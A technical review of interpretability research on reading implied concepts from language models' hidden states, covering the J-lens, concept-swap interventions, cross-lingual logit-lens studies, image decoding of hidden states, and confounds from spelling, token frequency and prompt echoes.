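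The revision also reads a live hidden state by listing the cached words whose signs best match it at the same layer. For "the capital of France is", the best matches at the last position include "capital", "city" and "currency" by 12% of the network's depth. London, Madrid and Paris appear by 38%, and Paris dominates only near 75%. Unlike the logit lens, this method compares each hidden state with words recorded at the same layer, so it doesn't depend on the output layer's directions.

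Another application uses a few words about weapons and violence to represent the concept of harm, with harmless words for contrast. Matching signs at the end of a prompt separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 in eight models, within the first 12% of the layers. Because harmful requests often contain violent words, Nalagatla and colleagues added harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "kill a runaway process". The AUC was then 0.86 to 0.95 in seven models and 0.79 in the eighth, within the first 19% of the layers.

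The same procedure works on image and audio models, but these have no vocabulary to cache, so Nalagatla uses labelled images and sounds in place of anchor words. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, at least one coordinate scored above 0.70 for 9 of 12 broad classes such as cats and insects. In a model trained to classify images, the count was 11.

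## Finding concepts that a prompt implies but never names

When a prompt implies France without naming it, a high reading for France can't come from the word itself. But hidden states can contain information that the model never uses, so a reading alone doesn't show that the concept affects the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by replacing an implied concept inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match the replacement.

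### Turning a spider into an ant

Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps, from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens finds it at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

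To make the swap, they first work out how much of each direction a hidden state $h$ contains. Let $v_s$ be the direction of the source word, "spider", and $v_t$ that of the target word, "ant". The coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the two numbers for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes closest to $h$. In matrix form, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ and $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone:

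$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s) .$$

Here $\sigma(c)$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged, and the second form is the first one multiplied out.

Suppose "spider" has the direction $(1,0,0)$, "ant" has $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the hidden state is $(2,0,5)$. The hidden state's inner product with "ant" is 1.2 because the two directions overlap, but its coordinates are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". Swapping these coordinates gives $(1.2, 1.6, 5)$, which contains 2 units of "ant" and no "spider". The third entry, which could represent anything else about the sentence, stays at 5.

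The factor $c_s - c_t$ matters because the swap hardly changes a hidden state that contains hardly any "spider". Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every position and over a range of layers, so that later layers can't simply restore the original concept.

A swap can also change words that aren't directly connected to the target. The model continues the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the line's ending to "morning light". If the swap had only made the model more likely to say "light", it would not have changed the earlier word "coming" to "morning".

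Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues distinguishes representing a concept from preparing to say it. One sentence implies France by describing a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and the ascent of an iron tower. The model was asked either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Using 63 such items on which the model did both reliably, the researchers removed the implied concept's J-lens direction at different depths. Removing it between 75% and 92% of the way through the network made the model less likely to say the concept. Removing it between 38% and 54% did not impair naming but made the model worse at avoiding the concept. At the earlier depth, the direction for "France" therefore does more than push the model towards saying "France", because the model also needs it to avoid that answer.

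### How often the swap changes the answer

Li and colleagues previously used the logit lens to find such intermediate concepts, and changed the model's answers by intervening along the directions they found. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens version on 50 two-hop factual prompts with known intermediate concepts. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement concept from the same category, such as another animal, and counted a success only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fits the replacement.

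The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With one trial per prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 67% for Haiku and from about 56% to 81% for the other two. These intervals are too wide to show that the method works better on larger models. Chance can't explain the success rates, though, because a random disturbance would rarely produce the one answer that fits an arbitrarily chosen replacement.

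These successes could also come from overlap between directions, like the overlap suspected between "France" and "Paris". If the "spider" direction overlaps with the "8" direction, and "ant" with "6", then swapping "spider" for "ant" would also partly swap 8 for 6.

In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps at different ranges of layers and found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its legs. However, the comparison covers only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5.

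Arithmetic shows the order of the steps more clearly. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21 and then 42 before it reaches 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the network and 42 about eight percentage points later, while 49 did so only in the final layers. Copying hidden states between prompts had effects at the same depths. An overlap between the directions for 21 and 49 wouldn't explain why the numbers reach the top rank in the order of the calculation.

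### One concept implied by many cues

"The animal that spins webs" is only one way to imply a spider. To find what different cues have in common, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts that imply the same concept in different ways and ask different questions about it. For China, one prompt might mention the Great Wall and ask for the capital, while another mentions giant pandas and asks for the currency. They averaged the hidden states for each concept and subtracted the average over all concepts:

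$$p_{\text{China}} = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{prompt implies China}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{all concepts}) .$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to the Great Wall or to a question about currency. Someone must sort the prompts by concept, so $p_{\text{China}}$ is a direction learned from labelled examples. It is therefore a standard for judging the J-lens direction, which comes from the word alone.

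They then split each average into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component is the best approximation of the average they could find as a non-negative sum of 25 J-lens directions. It typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the average's variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, they used each part to swap one concept for another.

| Direction used for the swap | Answer changed to match |
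|---|---|
| J-lens direction of the word | 60% |
| J-space component of the average | 61% |
| Remainder of the average | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The first two results differ by one prompt, so the word's own direction, found without any of these prompts, changed the answer about as often as a combination of 25 directions chosen to fit the labelled average. This is the best evidence so far that a zero-shot direction can capture what different prompts share when they imply a concept without naming it.

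The remainder also appears fairly effective, with a success rate of 28%. But a change outside the J-space can affect the J-space indirectly, if later layers use the changed information to recompute the concept and write it along the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by holding the coordinates of the 25 words, and of the concept's own name, at their values from an undisturbed run. The success rate then fell to 6%, or about 5 prompts in 90.

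The effect in the last result may not come from the concept's name alone, because the 25 words may also include associated words, and for some questions an associated word is the answer. For example, if "Beijing" is among the words for China, holding its coordinate fixed also obstructs the answer to a question about China's capital. The comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem, although some of the J-space component's effect may still come from such words.

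These percentages are also different from the share of variance the word direction explains. The word direction captures a small part of what the hidden states have in common when a prompt implies China. That part has a disproportionate effect on the answers to two-hop questions, but it may not on other tasks, and the model can use information about a concept that a reading along the concept's word direction misses.

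### One swap for sixteen questions

If the direction for "France" represents the country, replacing it with the direction for "China" should work whatever the question is about. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time.

They extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four question templates and four members. This gives 12 ordered pairs of members for each of the 16 templates, or $16 \times 12 = 192$ swaps in all. The swap produced the right answer for the target in 76 cases (40%). Doubling the change $h' - h$ raised this to 101 (53%).

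Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 trials, with a higher rate for months. France, the usual example in this field, belongs to the category with the highest success rate.

All of these prompts name the source concept, so the experiment tests whether a direction works across different questions, but not across different ways of implying a concept. Naming the concept does not guarantee success. The success rate was 40% on these prompts and 70% on the two-hop prompts, which never name the concept, though the two sets contain different concepts and questions.

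The alignment between the hidden states and the source word's direction before the swap predicted whether the swap succeeded. Gurnee and colleagues measured this alignment by the cosine between the two, averaged over the position of the word and the position where the model answers. The cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

Part of this relationship follows from the formula. The swap adds $(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$, so it makes only a small change when the source and target coordinates are close. In many failures, the model still gave the original answer but ranked the target's answer higher than before, which suggests that the swap pushed in the right direction but not far enough. Doubling the strength produced 25 more successes, which supports this explanation. The other 91 trials still failed, so a weak push can't easily explain all the failures.

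The model may calculate with small numbers without using the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from those of the words "three" and "four". Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The J-lens found 21 and 42 in the arithmetic example, so a general inability to read numbers is unlikely, but that example used numerals and a larger model.

When a prompt implies France without naming it, a low reading for "France" may mean either that the model hasn't inferred France or that it represents France along another direction. A failed swap doesn't show which explanation is right, because swaps fail in exactly the cases where the reading was already low.

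### From one language to another

Translation is another way to express a concept without using its English name. In many implicit prompts, the concept is also the likely next word, so finding it in the hidden states may only show what the model is about to write. Translation helps with this problem. If a model is about to write a Chinese word and the English equivalent ranks high in its hidden states, the English reading can't be just a prediction of the output.

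Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four example translations and then the French word "fleur", and had to give the Chinese word for flower, 花. In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only towards the end.

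Their cloze task is closer to an implicit prompt. The model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence such as "A ___ is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens", translated into Chinese. The sentence contains no form of the word for flower, and the correct output is again the Chinese word. Across 139 words, the English word again led in the middle layers. The English direction therefore detected a concept that a Chinese description only implied.

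Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that is partly independent of any language but closer to English words than to others. The readings would also fit a model that translates everything into English and then starts again, though the paper doesn't draw that conclusion. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, so part of the English lead could come from the lens. In either case, the English word was the better choice for reading these layers, even when both the prompt and the answer were Chinese.

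This may not hold for models with a different mixture of training languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues compared three models on 54 translation tasks between 13 languages in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). Aya-23-8B was trained on balanced data in 23 languages, Llama 3.1-8B was trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B was Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. For each layer, they used the logit lens to add up the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in every language.

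When the models translated from English to Chinese, English dominated most layers of Llama and Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA. In Aya-23, English was still the strongest between layers 20 and 27, but several other languages also had noticeable probability, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Across all 54 tasks, the output language significantly affected the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language affected 7.

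The English-to-Chinese example is weak evidence about implied concepts, because the prompt contains the English word. The Japanese readings are more informative, though Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and a dataset designed to limit this overlap may not remove it entirely. The comparison shows that an English word does not always give the best direction for a concept. In a model adapted to Chinese, the direction for 花 may detect the concept of a flower in layers where the direction for "flower" does not.

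Both studies only read the hidden states, so neither shows that the model uses the English direction to produce a Chinese answer. In one example of an intervention, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-lens. When they swapped the directions for these two words for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

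Here the swapped concept is also the answer, so the test can't show whether the model is using the concept as an intermediate step or preparing its output. The English direction for "long" may overlap with the direction for 长 and directly raise that word's score. A two-hop question in Chinese would be a stronger test. If swapping the English directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the number of legs in a Chinese answer, overlap between translations could not explain the change.

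### Drawing the concept

All these methods can find only concepts that have a word in the vocabulary, and they depend on the direction chosen for that word. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, avoid both limits by having the model draw what a hidden state represents. They use unified models, which produce both text and images. Asked "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", such a model can answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant.

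They take the hidden state at the word "animal", adjust it, and insert it into a separate request, "a photo of a thing", in place of the hidden state for "thing". The adjustment compensates for differences between the layer $\ell$ that the state comes from and the layer $R$ where it goes:

$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h - \mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h - \mu_\ell)\rVert} .$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average hidden states at the two layers, and $D$ rescales each coordinate to the spread it has at layer $R$. The constant $s_R$ sets the usual distance from the average. None of this requires training. Three other models then judge what each picture shows, and a reading counts as correct if at least two of the models recognise the concept in at least two of the three pictures.

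The strictest test used 30 pairs of descriptions that end in the same word. In one pair, for example, the first description implies an elephant by describing an animal with a long trunk, and the second implies a tree by describing a plant with a thick trunk. Braun and colleagues read the hidden state at "trunk" in both, and counted the pair as a success only if both pictures were correct. The four models succeeded on 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the 30 pairs.

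Braun and colleagues compare these results with chance levels of about 1, 2, 3 and 4 pairs, which they calculate by randomly exchanging the labels within pairs. Each level is half the observed score, as it must be whenever no pair shows the two objects the wrong way round. The levels don't measure how often a method that ignored context would succeed. Such a method would draw the same kind of object for both uses of "trunk" and almost always fail. The few successes are therefore more meaningful than they seem beside these chance levels, but most pairs still failed.

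On 16 two-hop questions like the one about the elephant, the pictures showed the unnamed concept far more often than the text lenses did. Braun and colleagues applied the text lenses to the same hidden states and counted a success if the concept's name, or its first token, was among the top ten. The table covers the questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Insertion layer $R$ | Picture | Logit lens | J-lens | J-lens, best later position and layer |
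|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8 of 28 | 10/15 | 0/15 | 1/15 | 5/15 |
| Show-o2 | 27 of 28 | 10/15 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 8/15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 24 of 42 | 10/14 | 0/14 | 4/14 | 14/14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 9 of 32 | 8/12 | 1/12 | not tested | not tested |

(The first three result columns are for the last word of the description, such as "animal", at layer $R$.)

The results at the insertion layer $R$ are biased against the J-lens, so they don't show that it misses most implied concepts. Braun and colleagues chose $R$ because pictures work well there. In BAGEL it is an early layer, where J-lens readings tend to be noisy, and in Show-o2 it is the last layer, where they mainly predict the next token. Only SenseNova-U1 has its insertion layer near the middle, and the J-lens did best there. The last column is biased in favour of the J-lens, because it takes the best result over many positions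 and layers.

The success rate of the pictures also depends on the questions. On a larger set of new two-hop questions, the pictures showed the unnamed concept in 10 of 35 cases for BAGEL, 15 of 30 for Show-o2 and 8 of 39 for SenseNova-U1, even though each question had several chances to succeed because Braun and colleagues tried two positions and six or seven layers. Drawing the word "animal" without the hidden state from the question almost never produced the right concept, so the successes come from the context.

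To compare implying a concept with naming it, Braun and colleagues repeated the original questions with an added sentence that named the object. In Show-o2, just before the answer, the pictures showed the object in 11 of 15 cases when the question only implied it and in 11 of 14 when the prompt named it. At the last layer, both counts fell to zero. By the time the model answers, it seems to represent the concept in much the same way whether or not the prompt named it, although there were too few questions to rule out a moderate difference.

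These pictures, like lens readings, don't show that the model uses what they depict. Braun and colleagues point out that a failed picture doesn't show that the concept is absent either, because the image generator may be unable to draw from that hidden state.

### How far the tests vary the wording

A reading is most useful if it works for any description of France, including untested ones. Among the J-lens experiments described here, only the one with averaged cues systematically varies how the prompts imply a concept. The 50 two-hop prompts describe 50 different intermediate concepts, once each. The sixteen templates vary the question but always name the concept, and the translation studies vary the language of a fixed set of words.

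Even the averaged-cue experiment doesn't show how much the readings differ between wordings, because averaging removes those differences. A success rate of 61% could mean that the direction works for most prompts about every concept, or for every prompt about most concepts. The difference matters to someone monitoring a model, who might occasionally miss any of the concepts in the first case but would always miss certain concepts in the second.

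A direct test would use many paraphrases of one concept, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", "the country where champagne comes from" and "the country that celebrates Bastille Day". It would fix the layer and position in advance and record the rank of "France" for each paraphrase. Prompts about other countries would show how often "France" ranks high by mistake. The ranks for the worst paraphrases would be as informative as the average rank.

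Gurnee and colleagues did compare individual wordings in an experiment where the prompt names the concept. They used the copying task from the citrus-fruit example and tried five to eight phrasings for each type of instruction. Mentioning the concept made its word reach the top of the J-lens in most trials, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept had little effect, but calling it irrelevant to the task reduced the readings considerably.

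In a related task, the model had to track the width of a line of text. On Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the phrasing. Some prompts were worded as requests for the character count and others, less directly, for the column number, so part of the difference may come from how well the model interpreted the task. Without a similar comparison of phrasings for implicit prompts, a low reading for "France" on a single description is weak evidence that the model does not represent France.

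## When the direction follows the written form instead of the meaning

High readings can mislead too. The vector for "France" has to serve everything the model does with that token, which includes spelling it and predicting how often it comes up. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the word's direction $d$ is a sum of separate parts. A reading then splits in the same way:

$$d\cdot h = d_{\text{meaning}}\cdot h + d_{\text{spelling}}\cdot h + d_{\text{frequency}}\cdot h + \dots$$

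Only the first term concerns the country. The other terms can push "France" up the ranking when nothing in the text is about France.

### Letters in the input embeddings

A language model receives " peace" as a single token rather than as separate letters, yet even older models can often spell. Their input embeddings contain some of this spelling information. Kaushal and Mahowald showed in 2022 that small nonlinear networks can predict which letters a token contains from its embedding, according to MW and JB, two writers on the forum LessWrong. MW and JB used linear probes on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and did almost as well.

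They then fitted one direction for each first letter. Choosing the letter whose direction had the largest cosine with a token's embedding identified the first letter correctly for about 98.7% of tokens, slightly more than the 96.7% GPT-J got right when prompted. When they sorted the vocabulary by cosine with the "S" direction, the first 2,132 tokens all began with S, which is half of all the tokens that begin with S. Other probes detected capital letters, leading spaces and endings such as "ing".

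Some of these scores may be too high. MW and JB scored the first-letter probes on the whole alphabetic vocabulary, which presumably included the training tokens, and a probe with 4,096 weights can memorise the few tokens that start with a rare letter.

The first-letter directions also affect the model's answers. In a prompt that asks for a token's first letter, MW and JB replaced the token's embedding with an edited one. Removing the component along the first-letter direction made little difference, and GPT-J still named the right letter for 94.5% of about 1,000 tokens. Reversing the component's sign raised the error rate from 5.5% to 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters of the same token.

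Removal probably did so little because the letters are ranked by cosine, and most embeddings have a positive cosine only with the direction of their own first letter. If the cosine is 0.10 for P and slightly negative for every other letter, removing the P component lowers the P cosine to 0, which is still the highest. Reversing the component gives −0.10, and another letter ranks first. Word directions can behave the same way, so removing the "France" direction from a hidden state may still leave "France" ranked first.

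Letters affect concept readings because the input embedding stays in the residual stream. If a prompt contains "Frank", the hidden state at that word includes whatever the embeddings of "Frank" and "France" have in common, such as the first letter. The effect of one letter should be small, since the cosines that MW and JB measured were mostly close to zero. It is more likely to change which of two close candidates ranks first than to put an unrelated word there. Word vectors may also encode pronunciation. Feucht and colleagues cite work by McLaughlin and colleagues that found information about how words sound in Llama 3.2.

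### The concept lens and the token lens

Feucht and colleagues found a way to filter a word's vector for meaning. They start from attention heads that copy earlier material from the text. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, while concept induction heads copy what a word means. A head's value-output matrix determines what it takes from a hidden state, so the matrices of concept heads should pass on mostly meaning. The concept lens is the sum of these matrices over a set $C$ of 80 concept heads:

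$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{(\ell,i)\,\in\, C} W_O^{(\ell,i)}\, W_V^{(\ell,i)} .$$

The token lens is the same sum over 80 token heads. To use either lens, one multiplies a hidden state by the matrix.

A small example shows why this could help. Let the first two coordinates represent meaning and the third represent spelling, and let "boat" be $(1,0,3)$, "coat" $(0,1,3)$ and "ship" $(1,0,-3)$. The inner product of "boat" and "coat" is 9, while that of "boat" and "ship" is −8, so the raw vectors group the words by spelling. A lens that drops the third coordinate changes these values to 0 and 1, which groups "boat" with "ship" instead.

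Feucht and colleagues tested the lenses on analogies in Llama-2-7b. To see whether Athens − Greece + China gives Beijing, they ran each word through the model after the phrase "She travelled to" and recorded the hidden states. They then applied the lens and checked whether Beijing was the nearest neighbour of the result among all the words in the task. The concept lens was right for 80% of capital cities, about as good as the model's own answers after five worked examples, while raw hidden states were right for 47%. Summing the matrices of all the heads gave worse results, so the choice of heads matters.

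The token lens reached about 80% on changes of word form, such as code to coding and dance to dancing, compared with 30% for raw hidden states. Noun plurals worked with either lens, but plural verb forms worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the ending of "searches" marks agreement with the subject and adds little meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, however, the sum over all heads did at least as well as either lens.

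When an analogy about word forms failed, the nearest neighbour was often one of the words in the sum. Feucht and colleagues find these errors hard to interpret. We would expect them if the difference between the vectors for "code" and "coding" is small compared with the rest of the vector for "dance", because adding it to "dance" then gives a vector that is still closest to "dance".

The lenses don't strictly separate meaning from form. Each head's matrix has a rank of at most 128 in this model, but the sum of 80 of them has the full rank of 4,096, so a lens strengthens some directions and weakens others without removing any. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions of a lens did not lower accuracy, so these analogies need at most a sixteenth of the dimensions, though the 256 directions of one lens may overlap with those of the other. The heads also come from different layers, so their sum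 does not correspond to any single step in the model.

Multiplying the hidden states of "France" and the prompt by the concept lens $L_{\text{concept}}$ before comparing them could improve the class-word probe. The analogy experiments don't show whether this works for implicit prompts, because they use explicitly named countries and capitals. Analogies between national parks and their states, which depend on facts more like those about landmarks, mostly failed. One would also have to choose the layer without looking at the answers, whereas the accuracies above come from the best layer for each task.

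### Common words score high everywhere

Many words owe part of their score to how common they are. In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm adds a learned offset $\beta$ to every hidden state. With $\tilde h$ for the normalised state before this addition, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = w_t\cdot\tilde h + w_t\cdot\beta .$$

The second term gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the text is about. Suppose this term is 4 for "the" and 1 for "France", and the hidden state contributes 0 for "the" and 2 for "France". "The" then scores 4 and "France" scores 3, although the hidden state contributes more to "France".

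In the independent test of the J-lens on GPT-2 small, this fixed term correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequency accounts for about 43% of its variance. Both lenses include the term because both end with the model's output step. Subtracting it made both much worse at predicting the next token. At the earliest layer, the median rank of the model's top next token worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Many next tokens are common words, so much of the lenses' apparent success there came from a term that does not depend on the prompt. The logit lens still beat the J-lens at every layer.

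A rank of 40,992 is worse than chance, since a random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000. The rest of the score must work against common words, perhaps because hidden states share a component that normally offsets the fixed term. Subtracting only the fixed term would then replace a bias towards common words with a bias against them. A safer correction is to subtract each word's average score over many ordinary prompts. If $\bar h$ is the average of $\tilde h$ over those prompts, this gives

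$$(w_t\cdot\tilde h + w_t\cdot\beta) - (w_t\cdot\bar h + w_t\cdot\beta) = w_t\cdot(\tilde h - \bar h),$$

which removes the fixed term and the shared component together.

A lens can score well just by favouring frequent tokens, as one variant of the J-lens did in the same test. It kept only the largest 1% of entries in $J_\ell$ and beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. This kind of failure is visible in the top words but not in the average rank.

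Models with RMSNorm have no such offset, but their word vectors can still encode word frequency. Frequency was one of the 27 concepts for which Park and colleagues found a consistent direction in LLaMA-2. A fixed bonus cannot explain why "France" scores higher on one prompt than on another, but a frequency direction can, because some hidden states raise the scores of common words and others raise the scores of rare ones.

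### Components that many tokens share

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for the strongest shared components in the output matrices of three models. The method is singular value decomposition, which rewrites every logit as

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i s_i\, u_{t,i}\,(v_i\cdot h) .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, $s_i$ is its overall strength, and $u_{t,i}$ is the weight of token $t$ on it. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest weights and averaged the cosine similarities between their unembedding vectors.

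| Model | Strength of first direction relative to second | Most tightly grouped tokens | Average cosine within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | English words in old spelling | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | Korean characters | about 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.9 | Punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" | 0.30 |

The Gemma group consists of words printed with the long s, a letter resembling an f that English printers stopped using around 1800. It includes old spellings of "itself" and "monsieur". The words share the way they are written, although a reader might take their average cosine of 0.88 to mean that they are near-synonyms.

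Miyashita concludes that old books had a dominant influence on Gemma's output matrix. The rarity of these tokens could also explain the grouping. With learning rate $\eta$, plain gradient descent changes a token's unembedding vector at each prediction by

$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,h ,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is almost never correct, nearly every update is $-\eta\,p_t\,h$, which pushes its vector away from the current hidden state. Over many contexts, rare tokens all move away from the average hidden state and may end up with similar vectors, whatever they mean. Comparing the groups with token frequencies would help to decide between these explanations.

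The lists also show only one end of each direction. Reversing the signs of $v_i$ and all the $u_{t,i}$ leaves the logits unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine which end counts as the top. If typical hidden states point away from $v_i$, the direction usually makes the listed tokens less likely.

Subtracting the average unembedding vector $\bar w$ from every token's vector removes what the whole vocabulary has in common. Since $(w_t-\bar w)\cdot h = \text{logit}_t - \bar w\cdot h$, all logits shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The subtraction changes cosines and any test that compares one word's score with a threshold. It does not remove components that only some tokens share, such as an old spelling or a script.

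### One vector for two kinds of Apple

Even a direction free of spelling and frequency effects may mix several meanings. Saurez and colleagues examined this by merging their fruit and company tasks, both of which include Apple. In one version, the token "Apple" was a single class covering the fruit and the company, and the probe reached 69% accuracy. In another, "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple" were separate classes, and accuracy was 65.7%. They conclude that both meanings coexist in superposition and that context changes how strongly each appears.

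The 69% cannot support this conclusion, because the probe does not need to distinguish the two meanings when both belong to one class. Suppose the model has a single direction for anything connected with the name "Apple", and prompts about the fruit and prompts about the company both activate it. The probe would put both kinds of prompt in the right class, even though the direction does not separate fruit from company.

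The version with two Apple classes does require the probe to distinguish them, but its overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probe did so. If the merged tasks kept their original sizes, there were 400 prompts, of which 100 were about one of the two Apples. An accuracy of 65.7% means 263 correct answers. The other six classes have 300 prompts, so the probe could reach this score while getting every Apple prompt wrong. That is unlikely, because Saurez and colleagues report that the prompts cluster around the right class words in two-dimensional plots. Still, the accuracy on the 100 Apple prompts would be much better evidence than the overall accuracy.

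The labels may also have helped, because "Fruit" and "Company" come before the ambiguous word and an attention head can pick up the category from them even if the vector for "Apple" alone contains neither meaning. The labels also differ in capitalisation, which input embeddings can encode. The gap between the two accuracies is only 13 prompts, so it is no evidence that either version works better.

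A more direct test would build a fruit direction from words like "banana" and "pear" and a company direction from the names of other firms, each measured relative to unrelated nouns. Suppose the vector for "Apple" had a clear positive component along both directions, while prompts about the fruit mainly matched the fruit direction and prompts about the company mainly matched the company direction. That would support the idea that the two meanings have separate directions. The word-sense test by Nalagatla and colleagues gives some evidence that context changes the reading of an ambiguous word.

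### Echoes of words in the prompt

Mentioning a word in the prompt can also raise its reading at later positions, because attention can carry information about the word there. The higher reading may look like evidence that the model has inferred the concept.

Such echoes can be strong. In the citrus-fruit copying task in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, merely mentioning a concept raised its reading almost as much as an instruction to think about it. When the prompt didn't mention the concept, its word almost never reached the top of the list. The reading stayed above this baseline even when the prompt called the concept irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people think of a white bear more often after being told not to.

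Some of these echoes carry meaning as well as form. For example, the J-lens showed "orange" although the instruction about citrus fruits did not contain that word. Such a reading correctly shows that the prompt has brought up the topic, but not whether the model is supposed to use the topic or ignore it. Other words on the list may give a hint. When the model failed to suppress a forbidden thought, for instance, "damn" appeared in the J-lens alongside the concept.

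The scoring may make echoes look stronger than they are. A trial counted as positive if the word ranked first at any layer for any copied token. With 25 layers and ten tokens, for example, the word has 250 chances to rank first. The near-zero baseline shows that these hits are not accidental, but the rates don't measure how long an echo lasts.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and counted, at each comma, how many list words were among the top 25 at any layer in the useful range. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at a time, and older ones dropped out. At a single layer, the number was one or two.

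In lists from a single category, by contrast, almost all of the list's 80 animals were in the top 25 after the model had read a few, including those it had not yet read. A high reading for "whale" in such a text may therefore mean only that the text is about animals. When the list changed category, most words from the old category left the top 25 within a few words.

An echo can also contradict the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with other properties, such as verb tense. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They also measured each property with a probe fitted to real examples, after removing its J-space component. The instruction left the probe's score within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas texts that actually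 had the property moved it by three to six. In this experiment, "python" in the J-lens reflected the instruction rather than the language of the code.

But a word in the prompt can also get a high reading because the model has selected it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. Both prompts mentioned both strategies, so an echo of the prompt should have raised the readings for both. Instead, at the final full stop, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one.

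Swapping the strategy directions between the two versions reversed both answers, so the happy prompt led to B and the sad prompt to A. This is good evidence that the reading reflected the model's decision, though only for one pair of prompts. "Sad" may also be associated with "change" in ordinary text, which could produce part of the reading without any decision. Telling the model to repeat after a sad outcome and switch after a happy one would distinguish this association from a decision.

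### Test prompts that separate form from meaning

Varying form and meaning independently is one way to measure the effect of form. The name "Jordan" allows this because it is both a country's name and a basketball player's surname. The readings in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Contains "Jordan" | Is about the country | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The poster advertises holidays in Jordan" | yes | yes | 9 |
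| "The poster shows the basketball player Jordan" | yes | no | 7 |
| "The poster advertises holidays in the country of Petra" | no | yes | 4 |
| "The poster advertises holidays in the country of the Colosseum" | no | no | 1 |

Prompts about the country average 6.5 and the others 4, a difference of 2.5. Prompts that contain the name average 8 and the others 2.5, a difference of 5.5. The name would therefore have more than twice as much effect as the country. A test set with only the first and last prompts would show a difference of 8 and suggest that the direction works very well.

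The simplest rule for implicit prompts is to leave out the concept's own word, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they compared lenses. A test set should also exclude closely related words that share part of its spelling, such as "French" and "Frenchman" for "France", and translations that are spelled almost the same.

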